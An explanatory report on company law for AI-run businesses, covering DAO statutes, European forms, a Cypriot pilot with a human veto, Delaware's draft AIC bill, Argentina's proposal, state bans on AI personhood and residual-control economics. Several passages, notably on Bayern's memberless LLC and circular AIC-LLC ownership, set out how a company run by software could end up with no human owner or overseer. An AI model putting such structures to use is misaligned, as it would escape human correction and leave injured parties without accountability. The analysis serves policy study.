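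The Marshall Islands allows software to manage a DAO but requires, in effect, that a human stand behind it. CoinDesk's *Marshall Islands Further Strengthen's Law That Made DAOs Legal Entities* (2023) reported that the country had incorporated almost 100 DAOs by October 2023, and that its original law had let every member but one stay anonymous. The Act, as amended in 2023, requires a report on formation and every year after that gives each beneficial owner's name, date of birth, address and passport number. It defines a "beneficial member" as anyone with at least 25 percent of the interests or votes or, if nobody has that much, whoever has actual responsibility or control. A DAO run by software that no human controlled would have no passport number to enter.

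The Bahamas' newer *Decentralised Autonomous Organisations Act, 2026* (2026), which received assent in March 2026, goes further by requiring every DAO to appoint a "responsible person" who is accountable for what it does. This can be an adult resident of the Bahamas, or a company registered there that names a human to act for it. The responsible person can sign contracts if the DAO has authorised it, and may reject a vote that would commit the DAO to something unlawful or contrary to its stated purpose. Refusing to follow a vote is risky, though, because the token holders may remove the responsible person and the regulator may impose personal liability.

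The Bahamian law also requires a DAO to tell the regulator immediately if its responsible person leaves. Until the DAO has a replacement, it may vote only on choosing one. If it has not done so within ten business days, the regulator may appoint somebody temporarily. Bayern's technique would make such a vacancy permanent. In a Bahamian DAO, the vacancy would block all other votes, although smart contracts already running might continue without a new vote.

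### English, German and Swiss law

In 2017 Bayern and colleagues searched European law for an equivalent of the memberless LLC. The ordinary British company did not qualify because it must have a human director. The British limited liability partnership (LLP) was a closer fit. It has its own legal personality, needs no board, and lets its partners keep their agreement private. An LLP needs two members, and both can be companies. Those companies could agree that a program would determine the LLP's actions, and then stay out of its daily business.

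If the two members were British companies, each would have a human director, so the humans would be only one step further back. The chain might contain no human at all if the members were American LLCs that had lost their own human members, but the arrangement would then be no more legally secure than those LLCs.

Bayern and colleagues also consider a bolder version in which both members leave at the same time. A member who knowingly carries on alone for more than six months becomes personally liable for debts, but if both leave together, this rule applies to nobody. No provision automatically ends an LLP that has no members, but a creditor could ask a court to wind it up, and the registrar could eventually strike it off because it had no member to sign its accounts. Bayern and colleagues call the idea speculative and think an LLP that kept its two members would be more stable. Since November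 2025, modified identity checks have also applied to LLPs, which makes it harder to use one unnoticed than it was when they wrote.

German lawyers have argued about companies without members for over a century. The German private company, the GmbH, can lose its last member if it acquires all its own shares, for instance by inheriting them from its only owner. In 1915 Max Hachenburg argued that the resulting "no-man GmbH" could last indefinitely. Others hold that any act that would create one is void. The prevailing view is that such a company exists only for a transitional period before dissolution.

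A central objection to the no-man GmbH, a company without members, is that it has no body able to make decisions. Bayern and colleagues point out that software could now make them. But this doesn't answer other objections, such as the worry that such a company is a way around the law on foundations. German law also requires a GmbH's managing directors to be human. Bayern and colleagues note that this rule might be challenged on constitutional grounds, but that the Constitutional Court upheld a similar rule in 2016.

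They conclude that a GmbH would need a human member as a chaperone. This seems too strict, because the provision they quote requires only a "person", and companies routinely own German GmbHs. German law does require the managing director to be human.

Swiss law does more to prevent ownerless companies. Co-author Daniel Häusermann first set out the Swiss position in a 2016 reply to Bayern. A Swiss corporation may not own all its own shares, directly or through a subsidiary, because nobody could then vote at its annual meeting. This also rules out simple cross-ownership. The board must have at least one human director, who may delegate management but not ultimate oversight.

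Swiss directors who properly delegate to human managers are liable only if they fail to choose, instruct and supervise them with care. Häusermann and his co-authors warn that courts might not extend this protection to delegation to software, so a director could be liable for the program's decisions as if they were the director's own. If a shareholder promised to cover those losses, a corporation might have a director who took no part in its business and did not mind the legal risk. This would satisfy Swiss law's requirement for a human director but provide little human judgment.

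### Foundations, which never have owners

A foundation is property that a founder has committed to a purpose. It has no members or shareholders, so a Swiss foundation doesn't need the steps an LLC must take to become ownerless. Bayern and colleagues imagine a wealthy founder who wants software to preserve an archive of the internet forever and does not trust future managers to do it. A foundation would suit this founder well, since its purpose can outlast everyone who helped create it.

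The drawback of a Swiss foundation is permanent human supervision. It needs a board of at least three human trustees, and a government authority oversees it. If trustees disappear, that authority can act to fill the vacancies. The foundation may run a business, but it needs beneficiaries. A program that maintained a public archive would have them, while one that existed only to keep itself running might not, although Swiss law allows some very eccentric purposes. An American LLC doesn't need beneficiaries because it may exist for any lawful purpose.

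The law has long accepted organisations without owners, such as foundations, but Swiss law does not allow one that also has no human trustees and no outside supervisor. The debate about LLCs tends to confuse having no owners with having no such oversight.

### A pilot using two Cypriot companies

*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) describes an attempt to build an AI-run company openly and under human control. An AI system would run the daily business of an operating company in Cyprus. A holding company would own the operating company and serve as its director, with the power to veto decisions and shut the AI system down. A human would control the holding company. Brensing chose Cyprus partly because it lets companies act as directors. The same design would not be allowed in the United Kingdom unless the operating company also had a human director.

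The operating company would publish quarterly reports and keep secure logs of its important decisions. It would spend half of its profits on research, legal initiatives and political advocacy on AI governance and the possible recognition of artificial entities. If it broke the criminal law or suffered a serious security breach, the AI system would lose its autonomy and the holding company would take over. The listed triggers do not include the death or departure of the human who controls the holding company, though the whole structure depends on that event.

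Brensing described the pilot as still under development, so it provides a design but no results. The design is a version of Arrangement A and seems legally much safer than a memberless LLC because a human can still overrule the software.

### Corporations without people and theories of personality

Reyes (2021), in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood*, uses companies run entirely by code to examine why the law treats companies as persons. She starts with a story that the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen published in 1986. In it, Rupert Personless founds a company that makes widgets. The company grows, sells shares to the public and hires professional managers to run it. Eventually it buys back all its shares, dismisses its staff and hands management to computers. Dan-Cohen thought this would change the company's legal status little. It could still own its factories and would still have to perform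 its contracts.

The legal scholar Elizabeth Pollman has called the story implausible because it leaves humans out. Reyes replies that blockchains and machine learning now make something close to it possible. Under current law, Personless Corporation would still break Delaware's director rule, and it could not buy all its own shares under Swiss law. The story is still useful for testing theories because it removes the humans and leaves everything else in place.

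Some theories of corporate rights depend on the people in the company. American courts have often given corporations constitutional rights on the ground that a corporation is an association of people and shares their rights. On that reasoning, Personless Corporation has no such rights because it has no people. If corporate personality is instead a fiction that makes trade easier, the company can keep its property and contracts even with no people in it. Bayern and colleagues describe a middle position, under which a company with only software in it could claim a right to property but not, for example, to free speech in elections. This position seems the easiest to defend, since customers need to rely on the company's contracts but lose nothing if it cannot campaign.

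Reyes argues that the law should look at each system in its setting, including what the technology does and which social and legal rules surround it, rather than apply one theory to every case. This would avoid treating a simple escrow program like a general-purpose AI, but it would give a registrar much less guidance than a rule requiring a named human director.

The table compares who can own each form, who can manage it, and what happens when no humans remain. An owner listed as "need not be human" can be a company.

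| Form | Must a human own it? | Must a human manage it? | What happens if no human is left? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware corporation | No, owners need not be human | Yes, every director must be human | It has no lawful board until the stockholders elect one |
| British company | No, owners need not be human | Yes, at least one director | The government can order a new appointment |
| British LLP | No, its two members need not be human | No | Creditors can seek winding up, and the registrar can strike it off |
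| Wyoming DAO | At least one human must control it | Members manage it, alone or with smart contracts | It dissolves |
| Marshall Islands DAO | It needs a member, and must identify its beneficial owners | No, a smart contract can | It cannot complete its ownership report |
| Bahamian DAO | No, but it needs a responsible person | A human must be, or act for, the responsible person | Voting stops except to find a replacement, whom the regulator can appoint temporarily |
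| German GmbH | No, on the better reading | Yes, its managing directors | On the prevailing view, it must eventually dissolve |
| Swiss corporation | No, owners need not be human | Yes, at least one director | It lacks a board that the law requires |
| Swiss foundation | It has no owners | Yes, at least three trustees | The supervising authority can step in |
| Brensing's Cypriot pilot | Yes, through the holding company | Software manages it, subject to a human veto | The listed triggers do not cover this |

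## What would new laws on AI-run companies allow or forbid?

Lawyers who want software to run a company have mostly had to adapt legal forms that legislatures wrote for human owners. In 2026, officials in Delaware and Argentina proposed new forms designed for AI systems. Delaware's proposal was a draft that had not yet been introduced as of November, and Argentina's was still before its Congress at the end of September. Meanwhile, several American states have passed laws that deny AI legal personhood.

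### Delaware's draft bill

The Delaware proposal grew out of the question of whether the state should let an AI agent start an LLC. GovTech reported that the Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, put the question to the state's AI Commission after telling it that an agent probably could not do so because of the "human touches" in Delaware's rules. A legislative resolution gave the commission until January 2026 to draft a bill, according to Delaware News, the state's press service.

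The Delaware General Assembly's bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is dated 2 June 2026. On 19 November, Quinn (2026) reported in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* that nobody had yet introduced it, and still linked to the June text. The local news site Spotlight Delaware expects legislators to take it up in 2027. Because the bill imposes a tax, it needs votes from three-fifths of the members of each house to pass.

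The bill would create a new type of company, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), and a regulatory sandbox in which to test it. In a regulatory sandbox, a government relaxes some of its rules so that businesses can try something new under supervision. This one would last 30 months, and each participant would have 24 months to finish its test. The Act would expire 36 months after enactment. The final report is due up to six months after the last test, so the Act could expire before anyone had to publish the report.

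A committee with ten voting members would decide who takes part. The Secretary of State chairs it and appoints two other members. The governor appoints four, two of them lawyers and two with experience of AI. The Attorney General, the Chief Justice and the chair of the AI Commission hold the remaining seats. Four legislators attend without a vote. Delaware's governor also appoints the Secretary of State, and so fills seven of the ten voting seats directly or indirectly, while a decision needs only six votes. The Chief Justice's seat is also awkward, because disputes over an AIC's transactions would go to the Court of Chancery, whose decisions are appealed to the Chief Justice's own court.

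An applicant lists the state laws, regulations and licensing rules from which it wants an exemption. The committee can grant only what the applicant asked for, and an agency that administers a rule can block an exemption from it. Criminal and consumer protection law still apply, and participants can still owe civil damages. Two members of the commission that proposed the bill told Spotlight Delaware that they could not foresee which exemptions businesses would want, so it is hard to judge how much the sandbox would relax the rules.

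The draft's definitions make the sandbox narrower than most accounts of it suggest. An applicant must be an "entity", which the draft defines to exclude individuals. Ana would therefore have to form an LLC to take part, even though the AIC rules allow a human to be an AIC's member. A participant may also test its product only with a "counterparty", which must be an entity too. Read literally, the draft would let an AIC rent Ana's house to a firm that needed staff housing, but not to a family. An AIC also could not run a shop like Andon Market, the San Francisco store where, as Quinn describes, an AI agent called Luna sets prices and hires employees. The drafters may not have intended this, since the draft also requires AICs to tell counterparties how to complain about consumer protection matters.

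### One member and an AI manager

Every AIC has exactly one member. Its manager is an AI agent, which the draft defines as software that makes autonomous decisions towards set goals "without routine human supervision or intervention". A manager must usually be a person, so the draft counts an AI agent as a "person" wherever that word refers to the manager, and for no other purpose. It also makes the manager the company's legal agent, which software cannot be under existing agency law.

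An AIC may pursue any lawful purpose except banking. Its public founding certificate must name the member and describe the business in reasonable detail, whereas an ordinary Delaware LLC can leave its members' names off its certificate. The manager and the member must each keep a signed record of all their own actions.

The operating agreement must summarise the AI agent's structure, abilities and training. The member may change all of these without amending the agreement, as long as the summary stays correct. A brief summary would therefore let the member replace almost everything about the software. If the company loses its AI agent, the member must run the business and choose a new agent within 30 days.

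The member keeps the sole power to sue in the company's name to enforce its rights. This contradicts the drafter's account in Spotlight Delaware, in which an AI agent could file lawsuits as well as defend them. The member may also dissolve the company, but could apparently sign that power away, as Ana could in an ordinary LLC. The draft's list of terms that an operating agreement may not change includes dissolution by a court and dissolution for lack of a member, but not dissolution by the member's own decision. As a backstop, each applicant to the sandbox must swear that it has the technical ability to terminate its AI agent.

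An AIC without a member dissolves at once. There is no 90-day period for finding a replacement, and the operating agreement cannot provide one. Membership ends automatically if a human member dies, a member company dissolves, or either goes bankrupt. A creditor, the Secretary of State or the Attorney General can also ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC that is short of capital, breaks the law or acts outside its stated purpose. The official who administers the sandbox can order an AIC dissolved without going to court, given reasonable grounds to believe that the participant has broken the rules or acted against the state's interests.

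### What an AI is presumed to know and intend

Many legal claims depend on a defendant's state of mind. For example, a seller commits fraud by knowingly making a false statement, and a plaintiff normally proves that knowledge with emails or testimony. Courts have less evidence of this kind when software makes the statement, so the draft includes presumptions about state of mind.

An AI agent and its AIC are presumed to know any fact that the agent "possesses, retains, or can derive from" its structure, abilities and training. Suppose a plumber reports in March that the boiler in a house owned by an AIC leaks carbon monoxide, and the AI agent files the report. In May the agent rents out the house and describes the heating as safe. The tenant would not have to prove that the agent had connected the report with that description. The agent is also presumed to have intended its actions and any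 consequence that an ordinarily prudent human would have foreseen.

The rule on knowledge is very broad when the agent is a general-purpose model, because such a model has learned from an enormous amount of published text and can derive much of chemistry, medicine and law from it. An AIC run by one might be presumed to know that a particular glue is toxic, even though no human landlord would know this. Courts could soften the rule by letting the company rebut the presumption, but the draft does not explain what would be enough to rebut it.

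These presumptions apply to the AI agent and the AIC but not to the member, so they help a plaintiff win against the company but not collect from the member personally.

### When the member has to pay

The member must put in enough money at the start to make the AIC "adequately capitalized", and must add more whenever needed to keep it so. The company must be able to pay its debts as they fall due and have enough capital for its business. It must also hold a minimum amount of cash, which the Secretary of State will set, and its assets must exceed its liabilities by more than that amount.

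Suppose the minimum is $50,000. An AIC has a house worth $300,000 and $60,000 in the bank. It owes $250,000 on a mortgage and faces a lawsuit that its accountants value at $100,000. It has enough cash, but its assets total $360,000 and would have to exceed $400,000, the sum of the minimum, the mortgage and the lawsuit. The member must contribute a little over $40,000. If the member does not pay, a creditor can enforce the obligation on the company's behalf.

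If a member keeps the company adequately capitalised, creditors cannot hold the member liable by arguing that the AIC was merely the member's instrument or agent. This protection does not cover a member who uses the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or who allows business that the member knew or should have known was outside the company's stated purpose. The draft defines "willful" unusually broadly, to include people who should have known that the law prohibited their conduct.

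Critics disagree about whether this protects owners too much or too little. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) cites Andrew Baker, a Berkeley law professor, who told the *Financial Times* that the shield seemed too generous and that nobody had adequately justified it. Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, reports that law professor Ann Lipton doubts that an AIC would give its owner the intended protection. Jenkins objects that nobody should want to protect "the owners of Skynet", the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films.

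The text gives at least one reason to share Lipton's doubt. Suppose a court orders an AIC to pay $5 million that it doesn't have. Under the draft, the member is not liable, "by way of contribution or otherwise", for the company's debts merely because it is the member. But the company is now badly short of capital, the member has a duty to restore it, and the person who won the judgment can enforce that duty. If a court read the duty literally, the member would have to pay the $5 million. A court could avoid this by holding that the duty does not cover losses that have already happened, though the draft contains no such limit.

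Baker's criticism is stronger when the member is an LLC with little money, because a duty to contribute is worth only what the member can pay. The draft partly addresses this by requiring applicants to prove that they are adequately capitalised themselves, but it doesn't clearly require them to stay that way.

### Whether a company with no human behind it could qualify

The draft blocks the most obvious ways for an AIC to end up without a human owner. An AIC cannot outlive its last member, and one AIC may not be a member of another, so two AICs could not own each other. But an AIC's member may be a Delaware corporation, limited partnership, statutory trust or LLC, and the draft does not require a human to own or control that member.

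Suppose Ana forms Holder LLC, which becomes the member of an AIC. Holder's operating agreement adopts the decisions of a program, and Ana then leaves. If Bayern is right about LLCs with no members, Holder continues, and the AIC still has the one member it needs. If Bayern is wrong, Holder dissolves once the deadline for finding a new member passes, and the AIC dissolves with it. Ana could avoid that risk by having Holder and a second LLC own each other before she leaves.

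An even shorter circle may be possible. The draft bars an AIC from being the member of an AIC, but not of an ordinary LLC. If the AIC's stated purpose allowed it, the AIC could apparently become Holder's only member while Holder remained the AIC's only member. Each company would comply with the rule that applies to it, and neither would have a human owner.

The draft does require the member to designate a human "member representative" and give that person's contact details to the company's registered agent in Delaware. The representative acts for the member and agrees to the jurisdiction of Delaware's courts. But the draft gives the representative no duty to supervise the software and no power to overrule whoever or whatever decides for the member. Holder could meet the requirement by paying someone to receive letters and sign forms.

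Within the sandbox, the committee is the more serious obstacle. It can refuse an application or attach conditions, and the applicant cannot appeal. If the committee asked who was behind Holder and found nobody, it would probably reject the application. It would be less likely to notice if Ana left Holder a month after admission, because an AIC must amend its certificate when its member changes but not when the member's own owners change. Patibanda-Sanchez told Spotlight Delaware she would like to move the AIC out of the sandbox and into permanent law if the tests go well. If the legislature did so without adding a rule about human ownership, Ana's circle would remain, and the committee would no longer be there to screen applicants.

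The draft does not affect companies that never apply. Anyone who thinks Bayern's technique works could keep using an ordinary LLC, which avoids the capital requirement and the public statement of purpose.

### The case for the AIC and the people making it

Supporters argue that AI agents will do business whether or not the law provides for them. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) makes this case most fully. John Nay also co-wrote the 2023 *Science* article that built on Bayern's reading of LLC law. He and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that a ban would fail and the activity would move offshore to anonymous systems that no court can reach, whereas an AIC gives an injured person a named company to sue, with money in it and a log of what the software did.

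Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee that studied the sandbox, makes a similar argument in Spotlight Delaware. He notes that the investment bank Morgan Stanley already gives AI agents access to stock trading platforms, and says nobody is clearly accountable when such transactions go wrong. His claim about accountability seems overstated, since a bank is already answerable for a bad trade by its software, which counts as the bank's instrument. The argument is stronger for software that nobody admits to owning, but the operator of such software is unlikely to apply for a supervised test. For a business that already has an identifiable owner, the AIC would mainly add the liability shield, in exchange for requirements on capital and records. Supporters could defend that exchange on its merits, as earlier legislators defended limited liability for ordinary companies.

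Some of the plan's supporters have an interest in it. Nay is the founder and chief executive of Norm Ai, which develops AI for legal and compliance work. His article with Patibanda-Sanchez describes Norm Ai as the leader of a public-private partnership that is developing "the framework for industry engagement" with AICs. Norm Ai reposted the article on its website as the announcement of its partnership with the state. Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, points out that the official who would run the programme wrote the case for it with the founder of the firm building it. According to Spotlight Delaware, however, the bill's principal drafter was John Mark Zeberkiewicz of the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger.

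Delaware also has a financial interest. Company taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue. Patibanda-Sanchez has called a new type of company "a huge benefit" to that income. Each AIC would pay $1,000 a year.

On 26 October 2026 James Comer, the Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Matt Meyer to request documents on safety assessments and industry's role in the plan. According to TechSpot, Comer warned that his investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting what states may do with AI.

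Comer may find the documents hard to obtain elsewhere because, under the draft, Delaware's Freedom of Information Act would not cover anything an applicant or participant submits to the sandbox's officials. Officials could share these records with other agencies, foreign regulators, auditors and grand juries, but a journalist could not demand to see an accident report. The public would see each AIC's certificate and the committee's final report, and counterparties would receive a notice that the company was a temporary test that the state did not endorse. The committee's rules would also be exempt from the usual procedures for state regulations, which normally include public notice.

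Quinn presents this as the proposal's big transparency question. Businesses have a reasonable interest in keeping their software and security confidential, and fewer would volunteer for a test that made these details public. These reasons justify withholding source code much better than they justify withholding accident reports. The secrecy is also hard to reconcile with Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez's promise to test AI commerce "in daylight", since the sandbox exists to gather evidence and outsiders would mostly have to accept the committee's summary of it.

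### Argentina's "non-human corporations"

Argentina's current law is stricter than Delaware's. El Cronista explains that the 1972 statute does not recognise a company without persons, who must be humans or legal persons that humans represent. On 29 May 2026 President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill to replace it. The law firm Marval's summary, *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, describes a general move from rigid structures to freedom of contract. The same freedom drew Bayern to the American LLC.

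Argentina's government calls its most novel proposal the non-human corporation. The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) describes it as a company run by AI agents or robots, with human shareholders optional. In that account, the company itself, rather than the AI, would sign contracts and hold assets, as in Delaware's draft, though some press reports describe the bill as giving legal personality to AI.

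Humans would still answer for such a company. In the most autonomous version, modelled on a DAO, a human legal representative must act for the company wherever the law requires a person's signature. A human promoter has unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. The company needs a human compliance officer wherever money-laundering rules apply, and directors stay responsible for the conduct of any AI system they set up or oversee. The promoter's liability matters most because it is the only duty that clearly puts a human's own money behind the company's debts. If it covers only obligations from the time of formation, it would do little for a customer harmed three years later.

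Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation, defended the bill before a Senate committee on 24 June. He told senators there was no reason to think such companies would be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* (Muñoz, 2026) lists the objections to the bill, which concern liability, state control, money laundering and jobs.

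The bill then stalled. Convergencialatina's *Lower house approves Super RIGI bill in first vote* (2026) reports that the lower house passed a separate package of incentives for large investments by 130 votes to 106 on the day Sturzenegger appeared in the Senate. Ybarra's *Senado* (2026) reports that the governing party revived the committee debate on company law in August. The bill had not become law by 27 September, and experts quoted in ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) called it a leap into the void. Another bill, the Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, would also provide for automated companies and DAOs, but it refers to human responsibility in its title and includes rules for identifying beneficial owners.

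The public argument over Milei's plan has been about accountability. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objects that removing an accountable human creates the kind of liability gap that company law is supposed to prevent. Milei had compared his plan to the Dutch East India Company, and Harari replied that the company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and then ruled the region as a private empire. Milei answered that a defined legal category would make AI-run businesses easier to regulate, since officials would have a named structure to deal with. This argument has the same weakness as Nay's, because a name on a register helps only if the company has assets or somebody behind it will respond.

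Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, objected that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop. Several American states have written much the same view into law.

### Laws that deny personhood to AI

Three states have passed such laws, and a bill in Ohio would go further.

| State | Status | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 | AI may not receive personhood, and nor may animals, inanimate objects or parts of the environment |
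| North Dakota | Law since 2023 | The state code's general definition of "person" excludes AI, animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment |
| Utah | Law since 2024 | Government bodies may not grant or recognise legal personhood in AI, or in animals, plants, land and bodies of water, among other things |
| Ohio | House Bill 469, introduced in 2025 | AI could not be a person, own or control property, or serve as a company's officer, director or manager |

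The references to land and water are there because environmental campaigners have asked courts and legislatures to recognise rivers and lakes as legal persons, which these legislators also wanted to prevent.

Under the new laws in Idaho, North Dakota and Utah, a program cannot own a house in its own name or be the statutory manager of an LLC. A court in any of these states would now have great difficulty accepting Powell's argument that agency law should count capable AI systems as persons.

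But Bayern's technique works even if the program is not a legal person, because Ana's LLC owns the house and signs the lease. A Utah judge who enforces that lease is recognising the LLC as a legal person, which the 2024 law still allows. Utah had created a legal entity for DAOs a year earlier, and the 2024 law did not abolish it.

The bans might still matter in a close case. Scherer's argument against LLCs with no members depends on what legislators would have thought absurd, and in Idaho he could now cite a statute that denies AI personhood. A judge there might conclude that the legislators would not have wanted software to get the same result through an LLC with no members. This would help mainly against companies formed in Idaho, because under the internal affairs doctrine an Idaho court would normally apply Delaware law to decide whether a Delaware LLC could continue without members.

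Ohio's bill comes closer to regulating AI-run companies, because it addresses company office and property as well as personhood. It would forbid an Ohio company to appoint an AI as its manager, which Delaware's draft requires an AIC to do. It might not stop a human manager from approving whatever the software proposed. An operating agreement that adopts a program's output doesn't appoint a manager, so a court would have to decide whether the program was in effect serving as one.

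The ban on controlling property could apply more broadly, depending on what "control" means. If software controls a house whenever it chooses the tenant and sets the rent, the bill would cover Ana's company even while she owned it and could overrule every decision. It might also cover a hotel that lets a program set its room prices. A court would probably avoid that result by reading "control" as a legal right over the property, which the LLC holds rather than the software.

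## What is residual control, and why does ownership settle it?

The reach of Ohio's bill depends on what it means to control property. Economists have a fairly exact answer, which came from a question about ordinary firms. A power station can get its coal by signing a long contract with the mine next door or by buying the mine. In 1983, Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart asked what the power station would gain from buying the mine that a contract could not provide. Their answer was residual control, the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. Hart later extended the theory with John Moore, and it became known as the property-rights theory of the firm. The economist Patrick Schmitz calls it modern economics' leading explanation of why some business takes place inside firms and some between them.

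### Deciding what a contract leaves out

In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) recalls that he and Grossman first looked for the answer in authority, since an employer can tell an employee what to do. But a customer whose contract lets it choose how many widgets to buy also has authority over its supplier, at least about the quantity. Hart and Grossman made progress only when they stopped assuming that contracts are complete, meaning that they provide for everything that could happen. Real contracts are ambiguous and omit important matters, so somebody must have the right to decide about what Hart calls "the missing things".

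Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, divide the rights over an asset into specific rights, which a contract lists, and residual rights, which are all the others. In their simplest example, a publisher hires a printer to produce a certain number of copies of a book. The book sells well and the publisher wants another print run, but the contract doesn't provide for one, so whoever owns the printing press decides whether it happens.

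The publisher could have bought the right to a second run in advance, along with the rights to change the paper, to jump the queue before Christmas, and so on, but nobody could list every right it might want. When listing rights becomes too expensive, it may be cheaper to buy the press, and with it every right that nobody has listed. On this theory, owning an asset means holding those unlisted rights.

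Contracts and laws still limit an owner's rights, but the owner holds whatever rights remain. A firm that has pledged a machine as security for a loan may need the lender's permission to sell it, and governments can restrict what owners do.

### Why it matters who owns the house

In Hart's version of the coal example, the power station and the mine have dealt with each other for ten years when ash content turns out to be important. The contract does not mention ash, so the mine can lawfully supply cheap, high-ash coal. It can also demand a high price to switch to low-ash coal, because the power station has settled next door and would pay heavily to bring coal from anywhere else. Economists call this hold-up. If the power station owned the mine, it could order the manager to dig low-ash coal and replace a manager who refused.

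People who expect hold-up change their plans to avoid it. Suppose Ana lets her house to holidaymakers and Ben manages it. Ben could spend $30,000 worth of time and money working out how to run cookery courses in its unusual kitchen. The courses would raise his and Ana's joint gains from nothing to $50,000, because Ana has a list of loyal guests who would come. But Ben and Ana cannot settle the matter by contract in advance, because no court could tell whether he had put in the effort. They would have to bargain over the $50,000 after he had invested the $30,000. Assume they would split equally any gains beyond what each could get alone.

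| | Ana owns the house | Ben owns the house |
|---|---|---|
| What Ben could earn from the courses alone | $0 | $20,000 |
| What they gain by agreeing | $50,000 | $30,000 |
| What Ben receives | $25,000 | $20,000 + $15,000 = $35,000 |
| What Ben has to spend | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Does Ben invest? | No | Yes |

If Ana owns the house, Ben's new skill is useless without her consent. He would receive half of $50,000, which does not cover his costs, so he doesn't invest. If Ben owns the house, he could earn $20,000 without Ana by running smaller courses for strangers. Only the other $30,000 depends on her, and his half of that brings his total to $35,000. He invests and ends up $5,000 ahead, while Ana receives $15,000 she would not otherwise get.

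Ben and Ana reach an agreement no matter who owns the house, so Ben never runs the courses for strangers. His ability to manage without her only affects how they divide the money. Grossman and Hart stress that an outcome that never happens can still distort what people invest.

Giving Ben the house is not always better. Suppose Ana could also spend $30,000 to find guests who would suit only this house, which would add another $50,000 in value. If Ben owned the house, Ana would expect to receive only $25,000 of that, so she would not make the investment. Transferring ownership encourages one person's investment but discourages the other's. Grossman and Hart conclude that one party should own everything when that party's investment matters much more, and that separate ownership works better when both matter somewhat.

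Grossman and Hart doubt that Ana could get the benefits of both arrangements by keeping the house and promising Ben a free hand. Her promise can cover only the actions she can list, and residual rights are by definition the ones nobody has listed.

Grossman and Hart's evidence comes from insurance, where some agents own their client lists and others sell for a company that owns the list. In the figures they cite, agents who owned their lists brought in about 65 percent of premiums for property and casualty insurance but only about 12 percent for life insurance. The theory predicts this difference because an agent's service affects whether customers renew a car policy much more than whether they keep a life policy. The pattern is suggestive but comes from a single industry, and Grossman and Hart discuss a rival explanation, that insurers are protecting what they spend on advertising.

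### Residual control and residual income

Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, distinguish residual control of a business from residual income, the profits that many people would say make someone its owner. Residual income is whatever remains after the business has paid everyone with a fixed claim, such as its staff and its bank. Control and income often go together, but they don't have to. A firm can get part of another firm's profits by contract, and needs to buy the other firm only if it wants to control the assets.

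Suppose Ana signs over 80 percent of the profits from her house to her sister but keeps every decision about it. When the roof leaks, Ana chooses between a cheap patch and a new roof, although her sister will bear most of the cost. Ana has all of the residual control but only 20 percent of the residual income. Trusts work similarly, since the trustee makes the decisions and the beneficiaries receive the money.

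Residual income is often worth little without some control. Hart gives the example of an investor who buys a share of a coal mine's future profits. The mine's manager can pay herself a large salary, or keep reinvesting the profits so there is never anything to distribute, and the contract might not forbid either. Investors therefore usually ask for votes as well. Another argument for giving the votes to whoever receives the profits is that this person loses money when the business makes bad decisions. Ana has much less reason than her sister to choose the right roof.

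Foss and Foss (2000), in *Assets, Attributes, and Ownership*, report that Hart regarded residual income as the weaker concept because people can divide profits in any proportion, while it makes little sense to hold 80 percent of a right to decide. They think he exaggerated the difference. Two drivers, for example, can share a taxi by each having full use of it on certain days. Hart answered that the right to sell the taxi, or to veto its use, cannot be split this way. But in a cooperative that decides by majority vote, no single member has a veto, and control may rest with a different majority each time. The theory can therefore identify a group as the holder of residual control without identifying any one person.

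Control can also move according to a rule the parties set in advance. Hart describes research by Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg on contracts between start-ups and venture capitalists. Many of these contracts gave the investor control of the board if earnings or net worth fell below a set level, and returned control to the founder as the firm did better. An ordinary loan works similarly, since the borrower keeps control of the assets as long as they make the payments.

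### Power over people who need an asset

Hart and Moore define ownership as a single right, the right to exclude others from an asset. The owner of a machine, for example, decides who may use it. Nobody can own an employee, but Hart and Moore show that owning the assets an employee needs gives the owner some of the control that owning the employee would.

"Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm" gives the example of a luxury yacht with a skipper, a chef and a wealthy passenger, the tycoon. The chef can spend 100 on learning a cuisine that only this tycoon wants and that the chef can cook only on this yacht. The meals would be worth 240 to the tycoon. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef has to reach agreement with both the skipper and the tycoon, and can expect a third of the 240. That is only 80, so the chef doesn't learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the tycoon could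 hire another skipper, so the chef has to bargain only with the tycoon. The chef can then expect half of the 240, which is 120, and learns the cuisine. The chef looks after the tycoon's interests without being ordered to, because the tycoon decides who may use the galley.

Hart (1989), in *An Economist's Perspective on the Theory of the Firm*, uses residual control to explain why an employer has more authority over an employee than a shopper has over a grocer. An employer who dismisses a worker keeps the tools and can hand them to somebody else, while a shopper who leaves takes away only their own custom, and the grocer keeps the shop. Hart was replying to Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz, who had argued that the employer has no more authority than the shopper because each can only end the relationship.

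This power is weak over anyone who is hard to replace. Hart notes that if only one person knows how to run the mine, that person can demand better terms from the power station as an employee almost as easily as before. The power is also weak in firms with few physical assets. When Maurice Saatchi left the advertising agency that bore his name, its shareholders still owned the agency but could not stop many of its key executives and some important clients from leaving with him.

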